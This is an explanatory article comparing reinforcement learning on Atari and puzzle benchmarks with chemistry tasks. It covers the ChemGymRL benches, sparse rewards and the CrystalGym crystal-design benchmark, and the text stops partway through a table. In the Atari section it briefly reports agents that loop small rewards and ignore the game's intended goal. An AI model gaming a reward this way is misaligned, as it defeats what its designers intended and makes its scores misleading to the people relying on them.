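# Why chemistry and materials discovery challenge reinforcement learning in ways that game benchmarks do not

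## What does reinforcement learning need, and what do games supply?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It acts, receives a number that rates the result, and adjusts its behaviour, without being shown the right answer. Researchers developed many modern RL methods on video games and small grid puzzles. Chemists and materials scientists have since tried these methods for running reactions, purifying products and searching for new compounds. How well they carry over depends on what they need from a task and how much of that a laboratory can provide.

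### States, actions and returns

An agent starts in the top-left corner of a three-by-three board and makes four moves, each to a neighbouring square. It gets a reward of 1 if it ends in the bottom-right corner and 0 otherwise. Researchers call toy problems like this grid worlds, and Beeler (2026) works through a similar one in *Understanding Problem Difficulty in Reinforcement Learning*.

This board can illustrate most of the vocabulary of RL. The square where the agent stands is the state, and a move is an action. The agent's rule for choosing an action from what it has observed is its policy. One run of four moves is an episode, the number of decisions in it is the horizon, and the total reward it brings is the return. An agent that moves at random will reach the far corner in one episode out of nine on average. It therefore succeeds by chance fairly soon, since a computer can run nine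 episodes in almost no time.

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of four things, $(S, A, P, r)$:

- $S$ is the set of states.
- $A$ is the set of actions.
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $r(s, a, s')$ is the reward for that step.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The model also assumes that the agent sees the state. Chess meets this assumption because the whole board is visible. Beeler uses poker, which does not meet it, to introduce the partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent receives only incomplete or noisy observations.

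Most agents try to maximise a discounted return, in which later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward that arrives on the fourth move is worth $0.9^3$, or about 0.73, of its full value at the start of the episode. When $\gamma$ is close to 0, only the next reward counts, and when it is close to 1, distant rewards count almost fully.

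Someone who knows $P$ and $r$ doesn't need trial and error. They can use dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end. With one move left, the squares next to the goal are worth 1; with two moves left, so are the squares two steps away, and so on until every square has a value. RL is for cases where nobody can write down $P$ and $r$, so the agent has to estimate what it needs from experience. The time and money needed to gather that experience are therefore central to any RL problem.

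### Two ways to learn

Value-based methods estimate how good each action is. They learn a function $Q(s, a)$, the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well from then on, and the policy is then simply to pick the action with the highest estimate. The classic version, Q-learning, corrects the estimate after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

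The term in brackets is what the step turned out to be worth minus what the agent had expected. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far this difference shifts the estimate. Suppose that on the small board all estimates start at 0, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The first time the agent reaches the goal, the estimate for its last move rises to 0.5 and nothing else changes. The next time it makes the move before that one, the estimate for that earlier move rises to $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5$, or 0.225. The reward's effect on the estimates spreads backwards one step at a time, and only along paths the agent revisits.

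A table of estimates works for nine squares, but a video game has far too many possible screens. The deep Q-network (DQN) therefore replaces the table with a neural network that takes the screen as input and outputs a value for every action. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes the additions that made this work. DQN stores past steps and trains on them again in random order, because consecutive frames are too similar to train on well. It computes its targets with a second copy of the network that changes less often, which keeps learning stable. It also limits every reward to −1, 0 or 1, so that the same settings can work for games with very different scoring.

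Policy methods adjust the policy directly instead of deriving decisions from a table of values. The agent plays a batch of episodes, and the algorithm then makes the actions that preceded high returns more probable. One lucky batch can change the policy too much, after which the agent collects bad data and may not recover. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) reduces this risk by removing the benefit of changing any action's probability too far in one update. Because PPO learns from what its current policy has just done, it needs a steady supply of fresh episodes, whereas DQN can reuse old ones.

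*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, which introduces a more general learner named Dreamer, says that PPO has become a standard algorithm. It also warns that moving RL to a sufficiently new kind of task, such as from video games to robots, takes substantial effort, expertise and computing power to retune the settings. This need for retuning is a reason for caution about moving RL to chemistry too, even before considering chemistry's own difficulties.

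### The Atari benchmark

The best-known test of RL agents is a collection of games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) provides a common interface to an emulator of the console, so that one agent can play dozens of games without game-specific code. The screen measures 160 by 210 pixels in 128 colours. The agent has 18 actions, made up of nine joystick positions, each with or without the button pressed. The reward at each step is usually the change in the score, and an episode runs from a reset command to the end of the game.

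Most agents see a simplified version of this. In a typical set-up, which *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) also uses, the software shrinks each frame to 84 by 84 grey pixels, gives the agent the last four frames together, and repeats each chosen action four times. The agent gets four frames because a single one doesn't show which way a ball is moving. Some information is therefore missing from each frame, but a fraction of a second of memory recovers much of it.

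*Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) notes that the customary training budget for Atari games is 200 million frames. At the console's speed of 60 frames a second, that is about 39 days of continuous play. The emulator can run at up to 6,000 frames a second, which cuts the time to a little over nine hours, not counting the time the learning takes. A stricter variant, Atari 100k, allows 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play at the console's speed.

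Because the games' scores are on very different scales, researchers usually convert results to a human-normalised score, which is the number of points an agent scores above random play divided by the number a human scores above random play. In Breakout, random play earns 1.7 points and a professional human tester 30.5, according to the reference values in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). The agent in *NASDAQ* (2026) averaged 17 points at Breakout under the 400,000-frame limit, which gives a normalised score of 0.53, roughly halfway from random play to the human tester.

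With a full training budget, DQN became in 2015 the first algorithm to reach human-level control in a large fraction of the Atari games, and RL agents later surpassed humans at Go and Dota. Agents stayed below human level on four Atari games for years. Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall require long exploration before any points appear, while in Solaris and Skiing it is hard to tell which actions earned the reward. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first agent to score above the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard set. Its comparison of four agents also shows that an average can mislead. MuZero, an earlier agent, had the highest mean and median scores but did hardly better than random play on the hardest 5% of the games.

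By 2025 researchers were using the games to improve the learning algorithms themselves. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (*disco rl*, 2025) had a large population of agents play the 57 Atari games and used their experience to train a network that serves as the learning rule, replacing an equation like the one above. The learned rule matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks, including some with games not used to train it.

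### Game-playing agents in 2026

Much of the recent work on games concerns general-purpose AI models that have had no training on the particular game. In the latest comparison on Atari, agents trained for a single game were still ahead. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on 30-second stretches of 20 fast games, pausing the emulator while the models thought. PPO agents trained for a single game were available for 16 of the 20 games and ranked first in 14. The general models often misjudged which way objects were moving. The strongest general models tested were GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models had overtaken by the time the paper appeared in November, so the gap may well be smaller now.

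Among slower games, GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the agent gets a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the agent gets no rule sheet, stated goal or intermediate reward. When ARC Prize (2026) released the benchmark in March, it put humans at 100% and the best AI at 0.26%.

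That gap closed within months. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. In December, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100%, again with the software that preserved its reasoning.

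An unstated goal is no longer enough to make a game hard for the best models. But ARC-AGI-3 still has a goal, which its designers defined. The program detects a win without error, and a wrong move damages nothing.

### What a game provides

An Atari agent gets the following from the emulator, and papers about game-playing rarely stop to mention most of it:

- Resets are instant. One command starts the game afresh, and another restores any saved moment of play.
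- Steps are fast and cheap, thousands of them a second, and they use up no material.
- The score is exact. The software reads it without error.
- The rules stay fixed. The original console had no source of randomness, so the same action in the same state always has the same result.
- Failure is harmless. A lost life costs points or time, and the next episode begins as if nothing had happened.
- The possible outcomes are known in advance. Every episode ends in a number, and a higher number is better.

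Being able to save and restore a game's state can by itself greatly improve play. Bellemare and colleagues compared their learning agents with a search method that tries out sequences of moves in the emulator, returns to the present moment and then picks the most promising move. In the game Asterix, the best learner averaged 987 points and the search averaged 290,700. The search had, in effect, a perfect model of the game's future and could undo moves without limit. It took about 15 seconds per decision, during which the game stayed paused.

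Because the rules are fixed, an agent can earn a high score by memorising one good sequence of button presses, without learning to react to anything. Machado and colleagues therefore recommend "sticky actions", a setting in which the emulator sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out its new one.

An exact score also does not guarantee that the agent plays as its designers intended. Some agents repeat a loop of small rewards endlessly and ignore what a human player would consider the goal of the game. In Tennis, early learning agents did worse than a policy of doing nothing, which avoids losing points by not playing. These are real defects, but a researcher can watch a replay, identify the problem and run the training again.

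### A flask as a reinforcement-learning task

Making dodecane, a chain of twelve carbon atoms, from chlorohexane, which has six, is an ordinary job in organic chemistry. In the Wurtz reaction, sodium metal strips the chlorine from two chlorohexane molecules and their carbon chains join, leaving common salt as a by-product. The chemist mixes the ingredients in a solvent, controls the temperature and waits. After dealing with any leftover sodium, which reacts violently with water, the chemist shakes the mixture with water, lets it settle into two layers and drains off the watery one, which carries the salt. The chemist then distils what remains to purify it. The solvent comes off first because it boils at a lower temperature than dodecane. Finally, the chemist uses an instrument to check what is in the flask and how pure it is.

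All of this can be described in RL terms, and ChemGymRL, a simulated laboratory that Beeler and others built, uses this same reaction. The state is the amount of every substance in every vessel, along with the temperatures and how far the layers have settled. The actions are to add something, heat, stir, wait, drain, collect or measure. The agent observes much less than the full state. It sees a temperature and perhaps the boundary between two layers or a spectrum, which records how much light the mixture absorbs at each wavelength. A natural reward is the amount of dodecane at the end, weighted by its purity.

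An agent needs equipment to run physical experiments, and a self-driving laboratory supplies it. In such a laboratory, an algorithm uses earlier results to choose the next experiment, and automated equipment carries it out. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) lists three components: automated instruments, AI that designs the experiments, and software that schedules the work and manages the data. One of its examples makes solid materials with an automatic powder dispenser and a tube furnace, linked to an X-ray diffractometer, an instrument that identifies crystals.

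Many of these laboratories do not use RL. According to Lee and colleagues, the most widely adopted method is Bayesian optimization, which chooses each experiment using a statistical model that predicts outcomes and its own uncertainty. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*, explain that this is enough when an experiment amounts to one decision, such as a recipe, followed by one result. There is then no chain of steps to learn, and the problem is close to a contextual bandit, in which the learner repeatedly chooses an option based on the circumstances and observes the reward. RL becomes relevant when the experiment is a sequence, with intermediate measurements, retries and decisions about when to stop. Chen, Wang and colleagues consider the POMDP the more realistic model for such cases. The dodecane job is one of them, unless the chemist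 fixes the whole procedure beforehand and leaves only a few numbers to tune.

Such a job differs from an Atari game in several ways. The reward comes at the end, and early steps limit what later ones can achieve. The agent cannot see most of what is in the flask, and measuring it takes time, money or some of the sample. Every attempt is slow and uses up material, and the agent cannot restore a spoiled mixture. Instruments drift and reagents vary from one lot to the next, so the same action can have slightly different results over time. Some mistakes are dangerous. Dodecane is at least a known molecule, whereas someone searching for a new material may be unable to specify in advance everything that would count as success.

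## What does a chemistry laboratory look like as a reinforcement-learning task?

ChemGymRL turns laboratory jobs such as making dodecane into tasks on which an ordinary RL algorithm can train. Beeler, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues explain in *ChemGymRL* (2024) that they built it so agents could train without the cost and danger of a real laboratory. They also wanted a new kind of test for RL, because they think chemical processing and discovery involve challenges "not commonly found in RL benchmarks".

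The ChemGymRL paper supports this claim with a table of nine branches of RL research, but does not test it by running the same algorithms on games. For each branch, the table lists the usual test beds, mostly games and simulated robots, and a possible use in ChemGymRL. It lists Montezuma's Revenge as a test bed for sparse rewards and Atari as one for partial observability, so games can present these difficulties too.

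*ChemGymRL* appeared as a preprint in May 2023 and in a journal in February 2024. Beeler repeats the results for the benches unchanged in a May 2026 thesis.

### Vessels and benches

A vessel in ChemGymRL is a record of everything inside a container, including amounts that the agent never sees. A bench is a workstation where an agent can change a vessel's contents, with its own observations, actions and reward. Agents can work at three benches, for reactions, extraction and distillation. A fourth, for characterisation, has no agent. It takes a vessel and returns an absorption spectrum that combines the peaks of all the substances present in proportion to their concentrations.

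All the benches use the same vessel format, so the output of one can go into another, and the benches can be used in more than one order. For example, a chemist could skip washing the salt out of the dodecane with water and go straight from the reaction to distillation. The solvent, diethyl ether, boils off first. The chemist then empties the collecting vessel and keeps heating until the dodecane boils off into it, leaving the salt behind.

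In the published experiments, including all those discussed below, each agent works at only one bench. Each episode starts with a standard vessel rather than with what an earlier agent left behind. ChemGymRL's documentation describes a lab manager that assigns agents and materials to the benches. Beeler and colleagues planned to train an RL agent for that job, but two years later Beeler still listed it as future work.

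ChemGymRL follows Gymnasium, a common standard for RL environments, so existing algorithms can run on it without changes. Its reaction bench takes about 0.87 milliseconds per action, or some 1,150 actions a second, compared with about 1,500 for an Atari emulator at full speed when the agent acts on every fourth frame. Agents can therefore reset instantly and practice quickly, as they can in games, so any difficulty they have must have another cause.

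### The reaction bench

At the reaction bench, the agent sees the mixture's absorption spectrum, the temperature, volume and pressure, and how much of each reactant is still in stock. It also receives the target product, coded as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that product's position.

An action is a set of continuous numbers. One raises or lowers the temperature, another changes the volume, and one for each reactant sets what fraction of its remaining stock to add. With four reactants, the agent chooses six numbers at every step.

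The reward is zero at every step except the last, when it equals the number of moles of the target in the vessel minus the moles of any product the experimenters marked as unwanted. A mole is the chemist's unit for counting molecules.

Between actions the simulator works out how far each reaction has gone. For a reaction in which X and Y combine to form Z, it uses the rate law

$$\frac{d[X]}{dt} = \frac{d[Y]}{dt} = -k[X][Y], \qquad \frac{d[Z]}{dt} = k[X][Y]$$

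The square brackets stand for concentrations. If the concentrations of X and Y both fall to half, the reaction runs at a quarter of its former speed, so it slows down as it uses up its ingredients. The rate constant $k$ depends on temperature through the Arrhenius equation:

$$k = A\,e^{-E_a/(RT)}$$

Here $E_a$ is the activation energy, the barrier that molecules must overcome to react, $T$ is the absolute temperature and $R$ is the gas constant. The factor $A$ is the value $k$ would approach at extremely high temperatures. For example, if a reaction has an activation energy of 50 kilojoules per mole, warming it from 300 to 310 kelvin (about 27 to 37 °C) nearly doubles its speed, and warming it from 300 to 350 kelvin makes it about 17 times as fast.

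An agent with a limited number of steps can therefore gain a lot by heating the vessel, although it gets no reward for doing so until the end. Each reaction has its own $A$ and $E_a$, so heat can speed up an unwanted reaction more than the wanted one. When several reactions compete for the same ingredients, the simulator uses a standard numerical method to solve their rate equations together.

### The algorithms and their training

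Beeler and colleagues tested five widely used algorithms, using ready-made versions from a software library. Two, PPO and DQN, are familiar from work on games. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a simpler relative of PPO without its limit on how far one update can change the policy. Soft actor-critic (SAC) and twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3) learn from stored experience, as DQN does, but can handle continuous actions. DQN has to pick from a list of separate actions, so they ran it only on the extraction and distillation benches. They used SAC and TD3 instead on the reaction bench, and ran PPO and A2C on all three.

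Each training run lasted 1 million steps, spread over ten parallel copies of the bench. After every 256 steps in each copy, the algorithm updated its policy or its value estimates. PPO and A2C used only the 2,560 newest steps, while the other three used a store of up to a million. At 20 steps per episode, one run on the reaction bench amounts to 50,000 complete experiments.

All five algorithms date from 2015 to 2018, so the results don't show how a newer algorithm such as Dreamer would perform. For comparison, Beeler and colleagues wrote a heuristic policy for each task, a fixed procedure based on their knowledge of the chemistry.

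### Making one product from the Wurtz reaction

The first test on the reaction bench extends the dodecane example. The agent has sodium and three versions of chlorohexane, which differ in the carbon atom that carries the chlorine. With R standing for a six-carbon chain, the reaction is

$$2\,\text{R–Cl} + 2\,\text{Na} \rightarrow \text{R–R} + 2\,\text{NaCl}$$

Any two chains can pair up, so three starting materials lead to six hydrocarbons.

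| Chlorohexanes that pair up | Product |
| --- | --- |
| 1 with 1 | Dodecane |
| 1 with 2 | 5-Methylundecane |
| 1 with 3 | 4-Ethyldecane |
| 2 with 2 | 5,6-Dimethyldecane |
| 2 with 3 | 4-Ethyl-5-methylnonane |
| 3 with 3 | 4,5-Diethyloctane |

The agent can make dodecane without the other five hydrocarbons by adding only 1-chlorohexane and sodium. Making 5-methylundecane requires both 1- and 2-chlorohexane, and some molecules of each will react with others of the same compound, producing other hydrocarbons as well. Table salt, the seventh possible target, forms whichever chains combine.

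Each episode starts with 4 moles of ether in the vessel and lasts 20 steps. Beeler and colleagues chose that length to give the agent time to find the best procedure while keeping the final reward close enough to the early steps to influence them. They thus deliberately limited the long delay before a reward, which is one of the expected difficulties of chemistry.

At the first step, the heuristic adds sodium and only the chlorohexanes that the target requires. It then heats the vessel. Beeler and colleagues expected this strategy to be optimal. It earns about 0.62 on average, while an agent that acts at random earns about 0.44, roughly 70% as much.

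Random actions do so well because a random agent adds some of everything, and almost any mixture produces a little of the target. On the three-by-three board described earlier, eight out of nine random episodes earn nothing. The reward on this bench comes just as late, but it can be partial, so even a poor episode gives the algorithm a result to compare with the next one.

Much of the remaining task is learning which reagents to leave out. Every unnecessary chlorohexane uses up sodium and diverts carbon chains into other products. PPO learned this and matched the heuristic for all seven targets. The best SAC and TD3 agents came close for a few targets, and A2C came close only for salt, which needs no selectivity. Averaged over ten training runs, A2C, SAC and TD3 did little better than random actions.

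More training did not help these three. All the algorithms settled on a policy within the first 300,000 steps and did not improve over the remaining 700,000. Beeler and colleagues describe the weaker policies as stuck at local maxima, where every small change lowers the reward although a much better policy exists. An agent that always adds a bit of everything could be stuck in this way. The experiment does not show whether better settings would have helped SAC or TD3, but it does show that several standard algorithms can fail even on a short, fast and fairly generous chemistry task.

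### A reaction that requires waiting

A policy for the Wurtz reaction can choose its action from the name of the target alone and repeat it at every step. Once the vessel contains the entire stock of a reactant, further commands to add it have no effect. Beeler and colleagues therefore invented a second set of reactions in which this no longer works for every target:

| Product (1 mole) | Ingredients (1 mole of each) |
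| --- | --- |
| E | A, B and C |
| F | A and D |
| G | B and D |
| H | C and D |
| I | F, G and H |

The letters do not correspond to real substances. The agent has 1 mole each of A, B and C, and 3 moles of D. Product E forms faster than the others, and unless E is the target, the agent loses a point for every mole of it.

Four of the five targets are simple. To make F, for instance, the agent adds A and D and heats the vessel. Product I takes two stages because the agent must first make F, G and H, which together need all four starting materials. If it adds all four at once, A, B and C quickly combine into E before they can react with D.

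Such a mistake lowers the agent's reward in two ways. The stock is exactly enough to make 1 mole of I, so the ideal reward is 1. If 0.1 moles of E form along the way, they use up 0.1 moles each of A, B and C, and the agent can make at most 0.9 moles of I. It also loses 0.1 for the E, which leaves a reward of at most 0.8.

The solution is to hold one reactant back. If the vessel contains A, B and D but no C, E cannot form, and A and B turn into F and G. Once most of A and B has reacted, the agent adds C, which combines with D to form H, and F, G and H then produce I. Adding C too early lets it react with leftover A and B to form E, while adding it too late doesn't give the last two reactions time to finish before step 20. Beeler and colleagues tested the possible times and found that step 6 worked best for their heuristic. Holding back A or B would work equally well.

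An agent cannot follow this plan by repeating the same action at every step. If it always adds C, then C goes in with A and B from the start, and if it never adds C, it cannot make H. The agent therefore has to choose each action using both the name of the target and what it observes about the mixture.

The heuristic earns about 0.83 on average over the targets, and PPO again matched it. The best agents from the other algorithms nearly matched it for every target except I. Even for I, the best agent from each of the four algorithms had learned to add two of A, B and C along with D, and the third several steps later. PPO and A2C timed this better than SAC and TD3.

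Product E caused a different problem. SAC and TD3 usually failed to make enough of it when it was the target, even though the recipe is a single step. Beeler and colleagues find this unsurprising, since making E lowers the reward for the other four targets. An agent can therefore learn to avoid E in general, even when E is the target.

### The extraction bench

A finished reaction usually leaves the product mixed with by-products. The agent separates them at the extraction bench using two liquids that don't mix, as in the washing step of the dodecane job.

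The agent sees a column of pixels that shows which liquid is at which height. Its actions include mixing, waiting, adding solvent, draining from the bottom, pouring between vessels and ending the experiment. Every action except ending the experiment has five settings, which control things like how much to pour or how long to wait. An episode lasts at most 50 steps. Beeler and colleagues allowed more steps than on the reaction bench because a good separation takes a more complicated procedure.

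The simulator doesn't calculate how liquids flow. It represents each liquid as a bell curve along the height of the vessel and keeps a clock $t$ for how far the mixture has settled. The centre of the curve for liquid $i$ is

$$\mu_i = (t - t_{\text{mix}}) \sum_{j \neq i} (D_j - D_i)$$

where $D$ is density and $t_{\text{mix}}$ is the clock's value for a fully mixed vessel. If there were only water, with a density of 1.0, and ether, with a density of about 0.7, the centre of the water would sink by 0.3 for every unit of time and that of the ether would rise by 0.3. The curves also become narrower, which makes the boundary sharper. Shaking the vessel turns the clock back.

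A separate formula determines how the dissolved substances move between the layers according to their polarity, a measure of how unevenly electric charge is spread within a molecule. The bench is a POMDP because the pixels do not show these substances, so the agent can see where the water is but not where the salt is.

The reward comes at the end and depends on solute purity, the target's share of all dissolved substances, excluding solvents. Beeler and colleagues give an example in which the target is dodecane and the vessel starts with 1 mole of dodecane and 1 mole of salt. The dissolved salt splits into 1 mole of sodium ions and 1 mole of chloride ions, so the dodecane's purity is 1/3.

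Suppose that the agent ends with 0.7 moles of dodecane in one vessel, along with 0.2 moles of each ion. The second vessel holds everything else, which is 0.3 moles of dodecane and 0.8 moles of each ion. The purities in the two vessels are

$$\frac{0.7}{0.7+0.2+0.2} = \frac{7}{11} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.3}{0.3+0.8+0.8} = \frac{3}{19}$$

The simulator averages them, weighting each vessel by its share of the dodecane:

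$$0.7 \times \frac{7}{11} + 0.3 \times \frac{3}{19} \approx 0.493$$

The reward is the improvement over the starting value, $0.493 - 0.333$, or about 0.159 when calculated from the unrounded values. A perfect separation would earn 2/3, and an agent that ends the experiment immediately earns 0. Without the weighting, an agent could score well by isolating one very pure drop and wasting the rest.

The heuristic for this bench follows the procedure an undergraduate would learn. It adds a solvent of opposite polarity, mixes, waits for the layers to form, separates them and keeps the one that suits the target. Beeler and colleagues had no exact solution for this bench, so they did not expect the heuristic to be optimal.

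Over 30 training runs per algorithm, A2C never achieved a return above zero, so its policies did no better than ending the experiment immediately. DQN did worse, with a negative return. Its best policy contained many actions that undid earlier ones or had no effect, and it did not learn to end the experiment.

PPO beat the heuristic, though its results varied a great deal from run to run. The best version, which Beeler and colleagues call PPO-XL, used more copies of the bench and 2 million training steps. Its best agents earned about 0.1 more than the heuristic. The first half of their procedure resembles the undergraduate's, and a second series of steps then increases the purity. A chemist would expect this, because washing a mixture twice removes more salt than washing it once. The result shows that PPO can discover a useful multi-step procedure from the final reward alone. It is weaker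 evidence that PPO can outdo a chemist, who would also have repeated the wash.

### The distillation bench

Distillation separates substances by boiling point. The agent can heat or cool the vessel, pour its contents into another, pour between the collecting vessels, or end the experiment. It observes the same kind of pixel column as in extraction.

Heat has one of two effects in the simulator. Below the boiling point of every liquid present, an amount of heat $Q$ raises the temperature by $\Delta T = Q/C$, where $C$ is the heat capacity of the contents. When the vessel reaches a liquid's boiling point, the temperature stops rising and the heat turns that liquid into vapour instead:

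$$\Delta n = \frac{Q}{\Delta H_v}$$

Here $\Delta n$ is the number of moles that evaporate and $\Delta H_v$ is the heat needed to evaporate one mole. Ether boils at about 35 °C and dodecane at about 216 °C, so over a wide range of temperatures the ether has boiled off and the dodecane remains.

The reward is again an improvement in purity at the end, but the solvent now counts as an impurity. A mole of dodecane in 4 moles of ether has a solute purity of 1, because dodecane is the only solute. Its absolute purity, which counts the ether, is 1/5, and removing the ether raises it towards 1.

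The same agent has to handle episodes that start with only the target in the ether and episodes that also include salt (or dodecane, if salt is the target). When only the target was present, the best agents from every algorithm learned the heuristic's procedure of boiling off the ether and stopping. When salt was present too, PPO and PPO-XL also collected the dodecane separately, as the heuristic does, while A2C and DQN did worse. DQN did about as well as PPO on average, but the best PPO agent was better than the best DQN agent. This was the easiest bench for most of the algorithms, and all of them did better than doing nothing.

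In Beeler and colleagues' detailed results, PPO beat the heuristic in extraction but only matched it for reactions and distillation, where they expected the heuristic to be optimal. Their introduction makes the stronger claim that only PPO consistently outperformed the heuristics on each bench.

### What the simulation leaves out

The user must define every substance and reaction in advance, with all the relevant properties, so an agent can find a better way to run a known reaction but can't discover a new one. Beeler and colleagues suggest replacing the rate equations with molecular dynamics, a method that simulates the motion of individual molecules, so that an agent might find new reaction pathways. The modular design would allow this without changing the agent's controls, but molecular dynamics would slow down every step, since the bench is fast because its equations are simple. They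 also suggest that the reward could depend on a desired property of the product instead of the amount of a named substance, which would bring the task closer to drug discovery.

*ChemWorld* (2026) presents another simulated laboratory and names virtual laboratories such as ChemGymRL among its closest predecessors. Researchers can configure the benches in ChemGymRL, but in ChemWorld they can also change the hidden laws of the simulated chemistry between experiments while keeping the agent's controls the same. This lets them study how an agent copes when the chemistry changes.

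The simulation also simplifies how solvents behave. Beeler and colleagues consider their approximations sufficient for introductory tests but not for real chemistry. For example, the extraction episodes begin with a mole of salt dissolved in ether, although real salt hardly dissolves in ether. A policy that works on this bench would need retraining, or at least careful checking, before it controlled a real separation.

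Measurements also carry no penalty. Beeler and colleagues discuss the costs of real measurements but leave them for future work. An agent at the reaction bench receives a new spectrum after every action, so it never has to decide whether a measurement is worth taking.

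## Why are rewards so rare, and what does that do to learning?

An agent at any of ChemGymRL's benches receives no reward until its last step, and most real syntheses would have to work in much the same way, because for much of the time there is no finished product to weigh or test. Someone could score the stages in between, but they would have to measure the mixture and also know which mixtures lead to a good result. For example, in the two-stage reaction that makes I, the best procedure leaves C out of the vessel for the first few steps. Someone scoring the mixture at that point could mistake the procedure for a poor one, because the vessel would contain no I and be missing an ingredient.

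Researchers call a reward sparse if it is zero at almost every step. The reaction bench fits this definition, but its reward is late rather than rare, because nearly every episode ends with some reward. Learning becomes much harder when almost all episodes finish without any reward.

### Nothing to learn from

If a Q-learning agent starts with all its estimates at 0 and never earns a reward, the correction after each step is $0 + 0.9 \times 0 - 0 = 0$, so the estimates stay at 0 however long the agent trains.

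Policy methods have the same problem. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, changes the policy's adjustable numbers $\theta$ in proportion to

$$(G - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $G$ is the return of an episode and $b$ is a baseline, often the average return of the batch. The second factor is the direction that makes action $a$ more probable. If every episode in the batch returns 0, then $G - b$ is 0 and the policy doesn't change. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this also holds for several newer algorithms used to train language models. The algorithms learn from differences between attempts, so a batch in which every attempt scores −1 is just as useless.

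*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports on a language model trained on a task far beyond its ability. The reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 training steps, all of which used computing time.

More sophisticated algorithms may not help. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, asked a small language model to find a path through a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten nodes each. They tried a plain algorithm and three designed for hard tasks, with better credit assignment, rewards for progress or an incentive for varied answers. All four failed completely. The credit-assignment method, for example, scores a step by whether it changes the model's chance of success, which was zero before and after every step. On a smaller network, where the model succeeded about 20% of the time before training, all four worked.

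The plain algorithm did learn to solve the large networks when half of its training examples were easier networks with five branches of five nodes. The choice of easier networks mattered, because when they had only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and stop. A chemist could try the same approach by starting an agent on separations it sometimes gets right by chance.

### A combination lock

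An agent at ChemGymRL's extraction bench has about 40 options at each step. Imagine a task with 40 options in which only one sequence of six actions earns a reward. A random attempt succeeds with probability

$$\frac{1}{40^6} = \frac{1}{4{,}096{,}000{,}000}$$

Simulating an action on that bench takes about 0.47 milliseconds, so reaching the first success would take about 134 days of uninterrupted simulation on average. A robot that needed an hour per attempt would take around 470,000 years.

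If the lock clicked whenever an action was right, the agent could find each action in about 40 guesses on average, or about 240 for all six. Most remedies for sparse rewards try to provide similar intermediate feedback.

Real tasks are usually easier than this lock because many sequences succeed at least partly. Adding somewhat too much solvent still separates something, and waiting a little too long often does no harm. If four of the 40 options were good enough at every step, the chance of success would rise to one in a million, and the simulated search would take 47 minutes. The reward can also be graded, as it is in the Wurtz reaction.

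Partial success helps less when small improvements don't lead to a good solution. There is also no partial success to learn from when most attempts produce nothing anyone can score, as sometimes happens in the search for new materials.

### Rare, noisy and missing rewards

Three different problems can make a reward hard to learn from:

- **Rare reward.** Most attempts really are failures and correctly score zero. The agent needs a better way to find successes.
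- **Noisy reward.** The score of a given attempt varies from one measurement to the next. Repeating the measurement and averaging will help, unless the instrument is always wrong in the same direction.
- **Failed evaluation.** The attempt gets no score at all, perhaps because an instrument jams or a calculation doesn't finish. The algorithm still needs a number, so a programmer has to choose one, usually a penalty. The agent then can't distinguish a bad material from a good one that the software couldn't handle.

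A benchmark for designing crystals suffers from failed evaluations and unreliable scores, and for one property good results are rare as well.

### CrystalGym

A crystal is a small block of atoms, the unit cell, repeated in all directions. *CrystalGym* (Govindarajan, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) fixes the shape of the cell and the positions of its atoms, and lets an agent choose the chemical element for each position. It uses seven cubic crystals from the Materials Project, a public database, with four to eight atomic sites per cell. The agent fills one site per step, and the episode ends when the cell is full.

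Once the agent has filled the cell, density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method for computing material properties, provides the score. A half-filled cell is not a valid crystal, so the agent gets no reward before the end. Placing an atom takes almost no time, but scoring the result takes about 20 seconds for two of the properties and 130 for the other. A cell with eight sites and 18 elements to choose from has about 11 billion possible fillings, and scoring them all at 20 seconds each would take about 7,000 years.

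The agent has to hit a target value $\hat p$ for one of three properties. Density is mass per volume, and bulk modulus measures how strongly a material resists compression. The band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current. It is zero in metals and 1.12 electronvolts (eV) in silicon, which is also the easier of the two targets. The reward depends on the computed value $p$:

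| | Density | Bulk modulus | Band gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easier target | 3 g/cm³ | 300 GPa | 1.12 eV |
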